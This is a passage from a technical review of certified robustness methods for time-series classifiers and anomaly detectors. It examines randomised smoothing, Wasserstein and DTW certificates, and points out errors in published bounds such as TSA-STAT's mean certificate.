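where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. As long as this share stays above one half, A remains the most common label. The certified radius, as *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) also gives it, is therefore

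$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With σ = 0.5 and $p_A$ = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. Spread evenly over the 180 readings of a RacketSports window, this permits a change of 0.048 per reading. Over the 24,705 readings of a Heartbeat window, it permits only 0.004. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every reading, so f must handle random changes far larger than the deliberate ones the certificate covers.

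Nobody knows $p_A$ exactly, so researchers estimate a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies. Even if all 1,000 copies in a sample receive label A, the limit is only about 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius cannot exceed about 1.23. More noise gives larger radii but makes it harder for f to recognise the signal. The guarantee applies only to g, which is much slower than f because it runs f on every copy.

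*Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* tested smoothing on single-channel UCR time series datasets and found that it "performs modestly", especially where the original classifier was fragile. The usual remedy is to train several networks and average their outputs, which makes the votes on noisy copies more consistent and so raises $p_A$.

The self-ensemble method gets a similar effect from one network. During training, it sets random time steps to zero, with a new pattern each time. For predictions, it averages the network's outputs for each noisy copy over m such patterns, which are fixed in advance because the proof requires f to be deterministic.

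Averaging helps less when the outputs are correlated. Averaging ten independent outputs would reduce the variance to a tenth, but with a correlation of 0.5 between them it falls only to 55%. The method significantly outperformed single models for convolutional and attention-based networks, and it matched or exceeded an average of separately trained networks. It avoids training m separate networks, but each prediction still runs the network m times on every noisy copy.

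Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data*, tried smoothing with a distance that accounts for time. The Wasserstein distance treats the readings as amounts of material and measures how much material must move along the time axis, and how far, to turn one series into another. Moving the pulse in (0,0,1,0,0) one step later gives a distance of 1, and moving it to the first step gives a distance of 2. The Wasserstein distance therefore grows with the size of the shift, while the $l_2$ distance is the same for both moves.

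To certify robustness under the Wasserstein distance, Wang and colleagues added noise to the amounts moved between time steps instead of to the readings. The distance then becomes an $l_1$ norm on those amounts, for which certificates already exist. On single-channel ECG data, the defence recovered some accuracy against their own attack, but they found it limited in many cases.

### TSA-STAT's certificate

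Belkhouja and Doppa aimed for a certificate that covers changes in statistical features, starting with the mean. Their algorithm chooses a shift $\mu_P$ for each channel and a covariance matrix Σ. It then draws Gaussian noise from two distributions with covariance Σ, one with mean $\mu_P$ and one with mean zero. It adds noise from each distribution to thousands of copies of X and records how often the classifier returns each label.

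If the most common label differs between the two kinds of noise, the algorithm declines to give a certificate. If every copy with shifted noise receives the same label, it returns the largest entry of $\mu_P$ as the bound. Otherwise, it takes the shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the two most common labels under shifted noise and computes

$$\delta^2 = \max_{\alpha\ne 1}\; \frac{2}{\alpha S}\left[-\ln\!\left(1-p_1-p_2+2\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p_1^{1-\alpha}+p_2^{1-\alpha}\big)\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)\right],$$

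where S is the sum of all entries of Σ. The part in square brackets is the smallest difference between two lists of label shares that could change which label comes first. The difference is measured by the Rényi divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions.

Belkhouja and Doppa conclude that the classifier gives the same label to every signal whose channel means are within δ of those of X. This cannot be right, because z-normalisation gives every channel of every window a mean of 0. A certificate for one window would then imply that the classifier gives all windows the same label.

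Raw data have the same problem. The pulse (0,0,1,0,0) has the same mean as a flat line at 0.2, so no classifier with such a certificate could give them different labels. Any two windows with similar means and different predicted labels disprove a certificate that covers both. Walking and jogging with a phone in the same position could easily produce such a pair.

The error is in the step from noise to signals. The algorithm tests the effect of adding noise with a constant shift to X. A constant shift is only one way to change the mean, and the test does not cover changes that reshape the signal but keep its mean the same. A correct version could guarantee that the smoothed classifier ignores a small constant offset in each channel, a far narrower claim that would still be useful against sensor drift.

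The formula also contains an error that affects this narrower claim. The Rényi divergence between two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance Σ depends on the inverse of Σ, but the published lemma uses Σ itself. More noise therefore reduces the bound, whereas in the corresponding $l_2$ theorem more noise increases it. For a single channel with a noise variance of 0.1, a value that appears in the experiments, the printed formula gives a bound ten times too large.

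These problems undermine the certified results. On WISDM, about 28% of the test windows received a bound of at least 1, and on HAPT, training on TSA-STAT examples raised the share of windows certified at a bound of 1 by ten percentage points. These figures may still indicate that the trained networks tolerate this kind of noise better, but they do not prove robustness to every signal with similar features. The bounds for RMS, skewness and kurtosis have the same weakness, because Belkhouja and Doppa derive them from the bound on the mean.

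### From a norm certificate to a DTW certificate

*Fortifying Time Series* presents a certificate for DTW. It applies to anomaly detectors, which score each window and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The method starts with a variant of randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the window and takes the median of their scores. If σ = 0.5 and at least 90% of the noisy copies score above the threshold, the median stays above the threshold for every signal within an $l_2$ distance of 0.64 from the window. The calculation is the same as for a classifier with $p_A$ = 0.9.

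The next step converts the $l_2$ radius r into a DTW radius e. The conversion is valid if every signal within DTW distance e of X is also within $l_2$ distance r. Checking this directly would require computing the DTW distance from X to every signal outside the $l_2$ neighbourhood, so the method uses the Keogh lower bound, which is never larger than the DTW distance and is much easier to compute.

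Suppose DTW may match time steps at most w apart. For each time step i, let $U_i$ and $L_i$ be the highest and lowest readings of X from step i − w to step i + w. DTW must match any reading of X′ at step i to a reading of X between these two values. If the reading of X′ lies above $U_i$ or below $L_i$, the excess adds to the DTW distance however the signals align. The Keogh bound is the square root of the sum of these squared excesses, and the DTW distance here is also a square root.

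An attacker can change X without any cost under this bound by staying between $L_i$ and $U_i$. The largest free change at step i is

$$\Delta_i = \max(U_i - X_i,\; X_i - L_i),$$

and the largest free change to the whole window has an $l_2$ size of $R = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$. If r is no larger than R, the attacker can leave the certified $l_2$ neighbourhood without raising the Keogh bound, so e = 0. If r is larger, the paper gives

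$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M,$$

where M is the largest $\Delta_i$.

This formula assumes that the attacker puts all the excess into one time step. Spreading it over several steps requires less excess, and the smallest possible value is r − R. With two time steps, free changes of 1 in each and r = 2, the printed formula gives 0.73, but the argument supports only 0.59. Some of the published radii are therefore probably too large. The largest is 2.35, but no radius above about 1.23 can be confirmed with the stated settings of 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5.

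*Fortifying Time Series* reports how the results depend on w and on the window length T. These are the figures for one detector on the Server Machine Dataset, which records the load on a cluster of computers:

| w | Windows certified, T = 50 | Mean radius | Windows certified, T = 200 | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.8% | 0.090 | 48.5% | 0.057 |
| 4 | 78.0% | 0.083 | 41.1% | 0.050 |
| 10 | 71.1% | 0.074 | 33.3% | 0.041 |

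More freedom to warp lets the attacker make larger changes without increasing the distance, so fewer windows receive a certificate. Longer windows have a similar effect. More noise increases the radii but makes detection much worse. With T = 50 and w = 4, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 increased the mean radius from 0.083 to 0.456 but reduced the detector's F1 score from 0.624 to 0.315. The F1 score combines missed anomalies and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1.

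The paper also reports that its detectors resist DTW-based attacks better than detectors with an ordinary $l_2$ certificate. On one dataset, the F1 score under attack was 0.948 with the DTW method, 0.761 with the $l_2$ method and 0.084 without a defence. The choice of distance cannot explain the difference between the two certified methods, because the detector decides from the smoothed score alone and the method uses DTW only afterwards, to calculate the radius. Changing w therefore left the F1 score unchanged in the experiments. The improvement probably comes from using the median and removing some of the noise before scoring.

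### Extending the DTW certificate to classifiers

*Fortifying Time Series* leaves classification to future work, and no version for classifiers appears to have followed yet. Randomised smoothing already gives an $l_2$ radius for a classifier, and the paper's argument would convert it into a DTW radius, but that radius would be zero for many signals.

For example, for the pulse (0,0,1,0,0) with w = 1, the free change is 1 at each of the three middle steps, so R = √3 ≈ 1.73. A DTW certificate needs an $l_2$ radius larger than this, but the flat line is only 1 away from the pulse, so a classifier with such a certificate must give both the same label.

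A tighter lower bound would not solve this problem. The later pulse (0,0,0,1,0) is at DTW distance zero from the original and at $l_2$ distance 1.41. Any $l_2$ neighbourhood that contains the DTW neighbourhood must therefore include the later pulse, and so also the flat line.

The same difficulty arises with realistic signals. For the earlier rhythm of two cycles a second, with three z-normalised channels of 128 readings, R is at least about 4.9 even when w = 1. Certifying a larger $l_2$ radius from 1,000 noisy copies would require a σ of about 2, twice the signal's standard deviation, and few classifiers would recognise a movement through that much noise.

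The method works best on flat windows, which allow no free changes, so R = 0 and the DTW radius equals the $l_2$ radius. However, the DTW certificate adds nothing for these windows because the two distances are the same. If much of the data in the anomaly experiments was nearly constant, this may partly explain why so many windows received certificates.

Researchers who need a guarantee against small time shifts can get one without DTW. As with norm-bounded attacks, they can shift the start of the window by up to five readings either way, then compute an $l_2$ certificate for each of the 11 versions. If all 11 receive the same label, the guarantee covers any of these shifts combined with any change in value within the certified radius. The radius can be small because it does not have to cover the shift.
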